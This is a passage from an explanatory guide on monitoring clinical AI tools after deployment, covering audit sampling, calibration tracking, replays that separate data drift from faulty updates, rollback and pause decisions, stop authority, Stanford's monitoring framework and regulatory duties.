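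The researchers offer several possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The chart can't distinguish between these causes. The team had also accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, so a single alarm is moderate evidence. The test was retrospective, so clinicians hadn't acted on the predictions, and it couldn't show how the method performs when they do.

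Simulations compared clinicians whose decisions were unrelated to the score with clinicians who over-trusted it and treated nearly everyone with a stated risk above 50%. When the real risk changed mainly among the highest-risk patients, over-trust substantially delayed detection, because almost all of those patients received treatment and dropped out of the monitored group. When the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike, over-trust had little effect on detection time.

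If staff treat nearly every patient with a high score, the hospital may have to leave some untreated at random to measure accuracy, or hide the recommendation for a random few. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes that ethics, regulation and daily operations can rule this out. Withholding a follow-up call is easier to justify than withholding treatment for sepsis. The method also assumes that staff learn the outcome immediately, so with a 30-day readmission measure, the hospital would have to add 30 days to every delay.

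### Auditing accepted and rejected proposals

The referral tool doesn't prevent anything, so its office can use a simpler method called an *audit sample*, a set of randomly chosen cases that experts score without seeing the system's recommendation. The office samples the proposals the coordinator accepted separately from those she rejected. If she is less alert after the update, she catches 25% of errors instead of 50%.

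| | Before the update | After, equally alert | After, less alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted per day | 184.6 | 180.0 | 186.5 |
| Errors among accepted | 4.3% | 7.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected per day | 15.4 | 20.0 | 13.5 |
| Errors among rejected | 52% | 65% | 48% |
| Overall error rate | 8% | 13% | 13% |

To get the overall error rate, the office weights each group by its share of all proposals. For the less alert coordinator:

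0.933 × 10.5% + 0.067 × 48% = 9.8% + 3.2% = 13%

Overall accuracy is therefore 87%, an error rate of 13%. If an office scored equal numbers from each group and didn't weight the results, it would get an error rate of 29%, because rejected proposals would make up half the sample instead of a fifteenth.

The same figures show that the coordinator catches about a quarter of the errors, because rejected errors make up 3.2 of the 13 points. The office doesn't need planted test letters to measure this.

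The audit detects a decline faster when the coordinator is less alert, which is also when the rejection rate is most misleading, because it has fallen even though errors have risen. With an alert coordinator, errors among accepted proposals rise from 4.3% to 7.2%, and the office needs about 1,020 scored accepted letters in each period to detect the change. With a less alert coordinator, errors rise to 10.5%, and the office needs about 280. If its experts score 16 accepted and 4 rejected letters a day, that takes 64 days in the first case and 18 days in the second.

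Most of the sample should come from accepted proposals, since they make up more than 90% of the total and nobody else will catch their errors. After four weeks of this audit, the 95% interval for an error rate of 13% runs from about 10% to 16%. The experts should read the two kinds of letter in random order, without knowing what the coordinator decided.

### Reviewers who disagree

Suppose the expert names the wrong clinic for 5% of letters and never makes the same mistake as the tool. The audit then counts 5% of the tool's right answers as errors. The measured error rate is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 12.6% before the update and 17.4% after it. Both rates are too high, but the rise of 4.8 points is nearly correct.

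A change of reviewer distorts the measured error rate more. If the new reviewer is wrong on 10% of letters, an unchanged tool has a measured error rate of 17.2%, which looks just like the effect of the faulty update. The office can guard against this by asking every new reviewer to score 100 letters that the previous one has already scored.

The same precaution applies if a language model does the reviewing. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that an automated judge can change when its developer updates it or someone revises its instructions. The paper recommends having the judge rescore a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases to detect such changes. It also recommends that clinicians review fresh cases, because a judge that does well on the old set may do badly on the current mix of patients. If the judge blocks some outputs before anyone uses them, the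 clinicians' sample should include blocked outputs too.

Having two people read every letter, with a third to settle disagreements, reduces errors. If each reader is wrong on 5% of letters, independently and never in the same way, the first two disagree on about 10%, and fewer than 1% of letters end up without a correct majority. In practice, several readers get the same difficult letters wrong, so the improvement is smaller. At four minutes a letter, a four-week audit of 560 letters takes 37 hours with one reader and 78 hours with this scheme. An office that can't spare the time could give a random tenth of the letters to a second reader, which is enough to estimate how often readers disagree.

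*Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, a study of eye screening for people with diabetes, recommends a check that takes less work, in which experts look again at about 5% of the images on which the software and the original human label disagree. This can correct human errors in the labels. But rechecking disagreements alone can only raise the software's measured accuracy, so the referral office should also recheck some cases on which the two agree, as it does when it compares versions.

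### Risk scores for five million veterans

The largest study of a decline in a working system examined the Care Assessment Needs score, which the Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate which patients will enter hospital or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) analysed 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans. The study took one score per person each December from 2016 to 2020, recalculated it with the original formula, and compared it with what had happened by the following March. Veterans in the top tenth of scores counted as high-risk.

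| | December 2016 scores | December 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans who had an event | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| High-risk veterans who had an event | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Event-free veterans marked high-risk | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |

The seemingly small rise in false positives amounts to 18,288 more veterans marked high-risk who had no event. Accuracy stayed the same because most veterans have no event and the tool correctly places most of them outside the high-risk group. The AUC was also stable, but calibration failed among the veterans with the highest scores, for whom staff rely on the score most. Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline between the 2016 and 2018 scores, so most of the change coincided with the pandemic.

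Much of this drop may have occurred because events became rarer, rather than because the algorithm got worse. The high-risk group always contains a tenth of veterans, however many events occur. In the first year, it included 48.4% of everyone who had an event. If the tool had kept finding that share as events became rarer, the proportion of high-risk veterans with an event would have fallen to 0.484 × 2.97 ÷ 9.99 = 14.4%. This is almost the observed value, so the tool was still finding nearly the same share of events.

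The reason for the smaller number also matters. Kolla and colleagues mention quarantine measures as one reason hospital stays can fall. Some veterans may have been just as ill as in earlier years but stayed at home, which would mean the reference answer had changed. If staff kept a veteran out of hospital because of a high score, that veteran would also count as a false positive.

Whatever its cause, the decline had consequences that were not visible in one of the service's quality measures. That measure, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, hardly changed, from 2.9% for the 2018 scores to 2.8% for the 2020 scores. But among the veterans who got a visit, the share with no hospital stay or death within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

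The study covers one health system and one version of the algorithm. It has only one score per year, so it can't detect seasonal changes. It also didn't measure whether the link between inputs and outcomes had changed, so it can't rule out concept drift.

### Four hospital systems after deployment

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during that time. Table cells with three values give the results before deployment, in the first six months after it, and in the remaining months.

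| System | Delay before outcomes | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis support | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The *calibration slope* is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as actual risks. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme. At a slope of 0.71, two patients whose predicted odds differ tenfold have actual odds that differ only about fivefold.

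Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorates before ranking ability does. The ward and sepsis systems fit this pattern, since their calibration slopes fell by 0.13 in six months while their AUCs fell by only 0.01. The scan system fits less well because its AUC had already dropped by 0.03. The slope and AUC also have different scales, so a larger fall in the slope doesn't necessarily mean that calibration declined more than ranking ability.

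The study also looked for signals that can be measured without outcome data. Missing inputs were most consistently linked to poor calibration, with standardised coefficients between −0.21 and −0.42, while changes in patient demographics had coefficients of only −0.03 to −0.06. Operators' responses to alerts, available for two of the systems, had coefficients of −0.06 and −0.07, with intervals that included zero. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic on rejection rates. But these are correlations over at most two years, and two quantities that drift over the same period can correlate without a causal link.

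Staff may have caused part of this result by responding to high scores and preventing some predicted events. The highest-risk patients would then have fewer events than predicted, which lowers the slope. The slope fell most in the ward and sepsis systems, which prompted staff to act through an escalation list and real-time alerts. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but did not model it. The study also has a single author and anonymised systems, so outsiders can't easily check it.

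### Tracking calibration and subgroups

The referral office tracks calibration by grouping scored letters by the tool's stated probability and comparing expected with observed errors. These letters are from a week following the faulty update, which did not change the stated probabilities.

| Stated probability | Letters | Expected errors | Observed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 840 | 8 | 59 |
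| 0.90 | 420 | 42 | 63 |
| 0.56 | 140 | 62 | 62 |

The tool makes seven times as many errors as expected on high-confidence letters, and no more than expected on those it marks as doubtful. A coordinator who checks mainly the doubtful letters would miss most of the new errors. Detecting the rise in the high-confidence error rate from 1% to 7% takes about 165 letters, compared with 586 for the fall in overall accuracy. If the experts scored 20 high-confidence letters a day, they would have enough in just over a week, without waiting for the clinics.

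Subgroups need to be checked the same way, but this takes longer. The office receives 40 letters a day about children. If the error rate on these letters rose from 8% to 18%, the office would need 174 of them to detect the change. Collecting them would take four or five days, plus the 21-day wait.

Feng and colleagues (2023) compared ways of monitoring a simulated readmission tool whose predictions influenced who got a follow-up appointment. They tracked the average share of predictions that proved right, the same share within chosen subgroups, and whether predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup. In each of 12 scenarios, patients' actual risk suddenly rose, either for everyone or for one group.

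Among the methods that accounted for the effect of appointments, the check for extreme risks was consistently the most powerful. However, an alarm from this check may mean only that the model was badly calibrated for some small group from the start. A monitor that ignored the appointments was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, partly because its measure had already dropped when the tool went into use, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios.

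Assigning appointments at random sped up detection when the change affected outcomes for patients who had an appointment, since few patients received one when clinicians chose freely. It slowed detection when the change affected outcomes for patients without an appointment, because it left fewer of them to observe.

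## From an alarm to a cause and a decision

When a chart crosses its limit, the referral office knows that one measure has moved, but not why. It needs the cause before it can choose a remedy. For example, going back to the old version undoes a bad update but can lower accuracy further if the letters have changed.

### Reading the signals together

Several measures together narrow down the cause better than any one alone. In this table, audited accuracy means the accuracy experts find in the audit sample. The last row applies to tools that predict a risk.

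| Pattern | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections up, audited accuracy steady | A new coordinator, or distrust after an announcement | Each coordinator's own rate and stated reasons |
| Rejections flat or down, audited accuracy down | The coordinator misses the new errors | Decision times, and errors among accepted proposals |
| Inputs shifted, nothing else changed | A harmless shift, or harm too recent to show | Audited accuracy on the kind of letter that became more common |
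| Proposals shifted, inputs steady | A version change, announced or not | A rerun of the stored letters |
| Inputs and proposals steady, audited accuracy down | Concept drift, a stricter reviewer, or an update whose errors cancel out in the counts | Hospital announcements, old letters scored again, and a rerun of the stored letters |
| Redirections up, audited accuracy steady | Full clinics, or new rules at a clinic | The clinics' reasons for redirecting |
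| Blank fields or unknown codes, and accuracy down from the same day | A data-feed fault | The stored input beside the original letter |
| Ranking steady, stated risks too high | Rarer events, or staff who prevent them | Outcomes of patients who received no extra care |

These readings are first guesses, because two causes can act at once and a measure that looks steady may just be too imprecise to show a change. With 20 letters scored a day for a week, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 92% is about 4.5 points wide on either side. A real fall of four points could easily go unseen, so that week's audit can't rule out a decline in the tool's accuracy.

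The office sometimes has to act before it knows the cause of a problem. If the tool sends a suspected-cancer letter to a routine clinic, the office should route all suspected-cancer letters by hand from that day while it investigates.

### Four steps, cheapest first

The office first confirms that the decline is real, because a broken data feed or a change in scoring can trigger an alarm even when the model hasn't changed. Someone compares the stored inputs for 20 wrong proposals with the original letters. The office also checks whether a reviewer has changed, and whether more letters than usual still have no verdict.

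Stanford Health Care routinely runs a version of this check. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe seven *automations*, which apply a fixed prompt to patient records for a fixed task. Each has a set of old cases with known answers. The team periodically extracts some of these patients' records again and compares them with the stored copies. A difference points to a failure in data retrieval or a change in how staff document care. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends also checking whether the software made its decisions at the right times, which requires logs that share one clock.

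Next, the office compares the timing of the decline with the version log and its list of other changes. It should plot each error on the day the letter arrived. If it uses the day of the clinic's verdict, errors caused by an update installed on 1 June will seem to start on 22 June, and the investigators may blame something else that happened that week. The last day on which the CUSUM was at zero gives a rough start date for the decline. A matching date only suggests a cause, since hospitals often make several changes on the same day.

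The third step is to split the results by site and patient group. In the example so far, the faulty update caused the whole fall from 92% to 87%. Suppose instead that a children's practice joined the network in the same month.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Letters about adults | 180 a day, 94% right | 160 a day, 91% right |
| Letters about children | 20 a day, 74% right | 40 a day, 71% right |
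| All letters | 92% right | 87% right |

Accuracy fell by three points in each group but by five points overall. The other two points were lost because the office now receives twice as many letters of the kind the tool handles badly. This split doesn't show why each group lost three points. The update could be responsible, or the right clinic for the same letter could have changed. To find out, the office needs the fourth step, a replay.

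### Working the replay

In a replay, the office draws 600 letters at random from before the change and 600 from after it, and runs both versions on them. Experts score the proposals without knowing which version made them.

| | 600 old letters | 600 new letters |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 552 right (92%) | 540 right (90%) |
| New version | 534 right (89%) | 522 right (87%) |

When the letters change, the old version falls from 92% to 90% and the new one from 89% to 87%, so drift accounts for two of the five points. The update accounts for the other three, since switching to the new version lowers the result from 92% to 89% on the old letters and from 90% to 87% on the new ones. At 200 letters a day, drift adds four errors and the update adds six.

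The office can measure the update's effect more precisely than the effect of drift, because both versions handled the same letters. If only one of the two versions is right on 7% of the 1,200 letters, the 95% interval for the update's effect runs from a loss of about 1.5 points to a loss of 4.5. The estimate for drift compares different letters, so its interval is wider, from a loss of about five points to a gain of one. The office would need about 3,200 letters from each period to detect a two-point drift reliably, according to the earlier sample-size table.

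Scoring only the letters on which the versions disagree isn't enough here, because measuring drift requires each version's actual accuracy in each period.

A replay's reliability depends on how accurately it recreates the original setup, so the office should first check that the old version still gives the logged proposals when run on the old letters. If two runs normally differ on 4% of letters and this one differs from the log on 10%, part of the original setup is missing, perhaps an old prompt or last year's list of clinics. The letters must also go in as the model originally received them. If the new letters contain blank ages because of a faulty interface, the fault will look like drift in the replay. The office can separate the two by filling in the ages and running the new letters again.

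A new headache clinic complicates the scoring, as it does with the regression set, because a strict reviewer will mark the new version wrong for sending old letters there. The office should list these letters separately, since the supplier meant the update to change where they go.

### When the effects do not add up

In the example, the separate effects of drift and the update add up to the whole decline, but in other cases they may not, as in this second replay.

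| | Old letters | New letters |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 92% | 91% |
| New version | 91% | 87% |

Drift and the update each cause a one-point decline on their own, but together they cause a five-point decline. The extra three points come from the combination, which statisticians call an *interaction*. For example, the new version might misread handwritten letters, which hardly anyone sent before the children's practice joined.

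No single way of dividing those three points is correct. Counting the update first assigns one point to the update and four to drift, and counting drift first reverses the shares. It is better to report all four accuracies and look for the letters that only the new version gets wrong. The office should also rule out chance. With 600 letters from each period, the 95% interval for the mismatch is about three points on either side, so even this example is borderline.

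The office needs only the accuracies on new letters to decide whether to roll back, because those are the kind it will receive tomorrow. Rolling back would raise accuracy from 87% to 91% in the second replay but lower it in a third.

| | Old letters | New letters |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 92% | 85% |
| New version | 90% | 87% |

Here accuracy also fell from 92% to 87% after an update. A manager who compared only those two figures would go back to the old version, and accuracy would then drop to 85%. This can happen when the supplier updated the system to handle a change, such as a new clinic or a laboratory's new units, that the old version wasn't designed for.

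### When the old version is no longer available

Hospitals often don't control how long a model version stays supported. In *Trust but verify*, a talk about monitoring at Stanford, Keyes (2025) mentions that the team was using several older language models that their suppliers would stop supporting within months.

Without the old version, the office can still fill in three of the four cells, because the log contains the old version's proposals for the old letters and the office can run the new version on both sets. The missing cell is the old version's accuracy on the new letters. If the effects of the update and the change in letters are additive, that accuracy would be 92 − (89 − 87) = 90%. The office can't test this assumption directly, but it can make a second estimate from the group figures. The old version was right on 94% of letters about adults and 74% of those about children, so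 with today's mix it would be right on 0.80 × 94 + 0.20 × 74 = 90%. The agreement is reassuring, but neither estimate would detect a change in which answers are right.

The office can compare the tool with a simple model that it owns and never changes. If that model also does two points worse on the new letters, the letters have probably become harder. If the office kept neither the old proposals nor the inputs, it can't separate the causes at all and has to choose a response based on the tool's current accuracy.

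### Choosing a response

| Response | In its favour | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | It is fast and restores a version with a known record | The letters or clinics have changed, or the old version is gone |
| Pause | It stops the tool's errors at once | Staff are out of practice or make as many errors alone |
| Narrower use | It keeps the tool where it still works | The errors are spread across all groups |
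| Recalibration | It needs little data and keeps the ranking | The ranking is worse, or staff prevented the events |
| Retraining or a new prompt | It can adapt the tool to new letters and clinics | Recent cases are few, or the repair breaks other cases |
| More human review | It can start the same day | Reviewers trust the tool too much or lack time |

In the replay with the children's practice, a rollback would cut wrong proposals from 26 a day to 20, still more than the 16 before the decline. The office could reduce errors further by also narrowing the system's use and routing the 40 letters about children by hand. The old version would then make about 10 errors on the other 160 letters, and a coordinator who is wrong on 10% of letters would add four, for a total of about 14.

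Pausing the tool altogether might not reduce errors. The same coordinator, working alone on all 200 letters, would send 20 to the wrong clinic. If the tool is 87% accurate and she catches half its errors, she would miss 13 wrong proposals and change 7 right ones, so 20 letters would still go to the wrong clinic. If she catches only a quarter of the errors, the total rises to about 26, and a pause would help. Handling all the letters without the tool would also take more than 13 hours of work a day, at four minutes a letter.

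Staff may also have lost the skill to work without the model. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn that this can make it hard to take a deteriorating model offline, and recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI. The referral office could have its coordinators route a few letters a day unaided, which would also provide the independent first choices described earlier.

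Recalibration suits the tool that selects discharged patients for follow-up calls, because multiplying the stated odds by 0.44 corrects every score. The correction's reliability depends on the outcome data. With the 300 patients in that example, the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected returns is roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Recalibrating the referral tool would change which proposals look doubtful on the screen, but it would not change which clinic each letter goes to.

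Retraining takes longest and can introduce new negative flips, so the retrained model has to go through the same staged release as any other update. Kellogg and colleagues point out that changing the prompt, or the documents a language model can look up, may fix a problem without a new model. They suggest a better screen or more user training when the problem lies in how people use the tool.

Some guides put the responses in a fixed order. DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, lists pause, recalibrate and retire. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal, and bases the choice on the level of risk. Risk is a good guide to how fast to act, but the remedy has to match the cause. For example, if a tool reads blank ages as zero, recalibrating it would waste weeks because the input error would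 remain.

### Who can stop the tool

An organisation has to settle in advance who makes these decisions. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), it needs to assign the authority to override a single result, to suspend the system across a unit, and to decide that the system is safe to switch on again. ECRI is a US non-profit that works on patient safety.

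Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the roles similarly in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers monitor outputs in aggregate and can have a model retrained, and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. They consider oversight most dangerous when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. For example, a coordinator is in that position if her manager blames her for misdirected letters but she can't switch off the tool.

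In the referral office, the coordinator can override any proposal. The office manager can suspend the tool for one clinic or for all of them, and must do so within a day if the audit chart crosses its limit. Only the manager and a senior doctor together can restore it. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* calls the conditions for suspending a tool "stop rules" and warns that without them a degraded model may stay in use. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that give each model three owners: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist. A small office may have to pay an outside data scientist.

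Many hospitals have had no such arrangement. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found through interviews that most institutions or research groups monitored their models ad hoc. One informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier nobody at his centre monitored anything, so the staff began by checking once a year.

### Showing that quality has recovered

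If the chart raises no new alarm after a repair, that is weak evidence that the repair worked. An alarm tends to come at the end of an unlucky run, so the following weeks would look a little better even if nobody had done anything. The office should judge the repair only on letters that arrive after it, and restart the CUSUM from zero.

The office also has to assume that accuracy is still poor until the data show otherwise. If the repair has restored accuracy to 92%, the office needs about 240 scored letters, or 12 days at 20 a day, for an 80% chance of showing that the error rate is below the 13% of the bad period. For the same chance of showing that it is below 10%, the most the managers said they could tolerate, the office needs about 1,300 letters, or 65 days. A reasonable plan is to lift some of the extra checks after the first result and the rest after the second.

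The reference rate should stay at 8%. If the rollback brings accuracy only to 90%, the managers may accept that, but they should record it as a decision.

Patients whom the tool misdirected in the meantime also need attention. The new version handled 4,200 letters in the first three weeks after the update. If the old version still runs, the office can give it the same letters and read only those on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree as often as in the earlier comparison, on 34 letters in 300, the office would have about 480 letters to read.

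### The Stanford framework

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care uses for both older predictive models and language models. Its monitoring plans specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. The framework covers system integrity (whether the software runs and gets its data), performance (whether its output is still accurate) and impact (whether patients or staff still benefit).

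One of the seven automations screens inpatients for possible hospice care. The table combines the measures and results from Shah and colleagues with the responsible roles listed in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the framework.

| | What Stanford tracks | Reported result | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Records processed, errors, timeouts and response times | Few errors in over 7,500 jobs, all automations together | Data and operations engineers |
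| Performance | Whether clinicians agree that a flagged patient may be suitable | 81% positive | Data scientists and informaticists |
| Impact | Share of confirmed patients referred to inpatient hospice care | 20% | Business analysts and the service's owner |

The team reruns an automation's test cases whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the language model behind it, and uses the results to decide whether to switch models. Clinicians' disagreement also prompts action. In Keyes's example, a tool recommends patients for a specialist appointment, and a clinician accepts or refuses each recommendation. If refusals rise over time, the data team looks for a change in documentation or adjusts the prompt.

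The remedy can also be a change outside the model. Tsering (2025), in *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*, describes a model that identifies primary care patients to refer to a heart and blood vessel specialist. OwnYourAI reports that staff changed the workflow after an impact review of the model found some measures below their thresholds, and that more patients then got the recommended examination.

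The 81% hospice figure covers only patients whom the tool flagged, so it doesn't measure how many suitable patients the tool missed. The clinicians also saw the recommendation before giving their judgment, so automation bias could inflate their agreement. Stanford adds these judgments to its test cases, which over time could skew the reference answers towards the current model and make a better successor look worse. Having clinicians label a few cases without seeing any output would guard against that.

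Stanford has no performance figure for the tool that selects patients for transfer to a less intensive unit, because it introduced the tool before it began collecting this feedback consistently. Shah and colleagues credit the tool with 1,700 transfers and at least $2.4 million in extra revenue a year, but those figures would hardly change if it began to choose somewhat less suitable patients. Another automation looks for infections after surgery, and its target is for reviewers to confirm only 10% of flagged cases, so a 90% rejection rate means it is working as planned.

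Keyes and colleagues say the effort and cost of monitoring are an obstacle for health systems with limited resources. Stanford's chat tool, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record, has a published running cost of about $1,500 a month in model fees, but that excludes the people who monitor it. Keyes and colleagues also call clinicians' time for labelling very expensive. Stanford reduces this cost by collecting clinicians' judgments during their ordinary work. Nigam Shah, the hospital's chief data scientist, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. For the referral office, scoring 20 letters a day at four minutes each takes about 490 hours a year, just under a quarter of a full-time post.

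### Monitoring language models by capability

A hospital that uses the same language model for dozens of tasks may be unable to run a separate monitoring plan for each. Kellogg and colleagues propose organising monitoring by *capability*, a general skill such as summarising, classifying or translating that many tasks share. They argue that a traditional model always degrades because it was trained on one bounded population and that population changes. A general language model was not trained for a particular hospital's task, so its failures are more likely to come from the prompt, outdated knowledge or the way people use it.

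Their example is a hospital that uses one model to summarize hospital stays, clinic visits and discharge instructions. Each task produces too few reports of missing information to stand out. When staff pool the reports, they find that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. A single step that shortens the input fixes the problem in all three tasks.

Pooling tasks can reveal a decline that is too small to stand out in any one of them. Suppose three tasks each produce 500 summaries a month, of which 10 normally have an omission. If the count for each task rises to 15, chance alone would produce a count that high about 8% of the time, too often to justify an alarm. The pooled count rises from 30 to 45, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time. But pooling can also hide a failure in a single task. If one task goes from 10 omissions to 20 and the others stay at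 10, the pooled count rises from 30 to 40, which is far more likely to be chance than the rise in that one task.

Stanford already does something similar for one type of error. According to Keyes, the team regularly estimates how often its language models make claims that a patient's record doesn't support, and compares the models across deployments. In August 2025, GPT-4o mini made such claims at a much higher rate than the other two models compared, and the team recommended replacing it.

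The proposal as a whole is untested, and the three-summary hospital is hypothetical. Kellogg and colleagues accept that nobody has yet settled the list of capabilities or the alarm thresholds, that one repair may not suit every task, and that very risky uses still need their own monitoring. Their argument about degradation is also limited, because a referral router can classify text as well as ever and still send letters to the wrong place after the hospital reorganises its clinics. Pooled monitoring would be a useful addition for the hospital, but the referral office would still need its own audit.

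### Legal duties and the ECRI project

In the United States, the duty to report depends on whether the software is a medical device. Under the FDA's device reporting rules, 21 CFR Part 803, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and device-related serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules don't cover a typical coding tool or appointment scheduler.

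The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act makes the provider, usually the supplier, mainly responsible for monitoring a high-risk system after release (Article 72). The organisation that uses the system must monitor its operation according to the instructions and inform the provider of risks. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that the purchase contract state who does which monitoring work. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Even once these duties apply, they may not cover a system that routes non-urgent referrals.

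Where no law applies, the referral office has to rely on its contract with the supplier. Besides continued access to the old version, the office should ask for notice of every update, access to the logs, and a promise that the supplier will tell it about faults that other customers report.

There is still little official guidance on methods. NIST, the US standards agency, reports repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI after release, based on three workshops in 2025 and a literature review. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, argues that the FDA's review before sale is insufficient for AI devices whose outputs can become unpredictable in use. It proposes that manufacturers periodically rerun their existing test data and that health systems pool their results in registries.

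On 18 November 2026, ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had contracted the organisation to help develop a method for evaluating AI-enabled devices in real use. Health Data Management reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part, and that Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and has received the first ones. Such reports can alert one hospital to a fault found at another, but, like complaints, they can't be used to calculate an error rate. The contract concerns medical devices, so the office that runs a referral router may have to adapt any resulting method.
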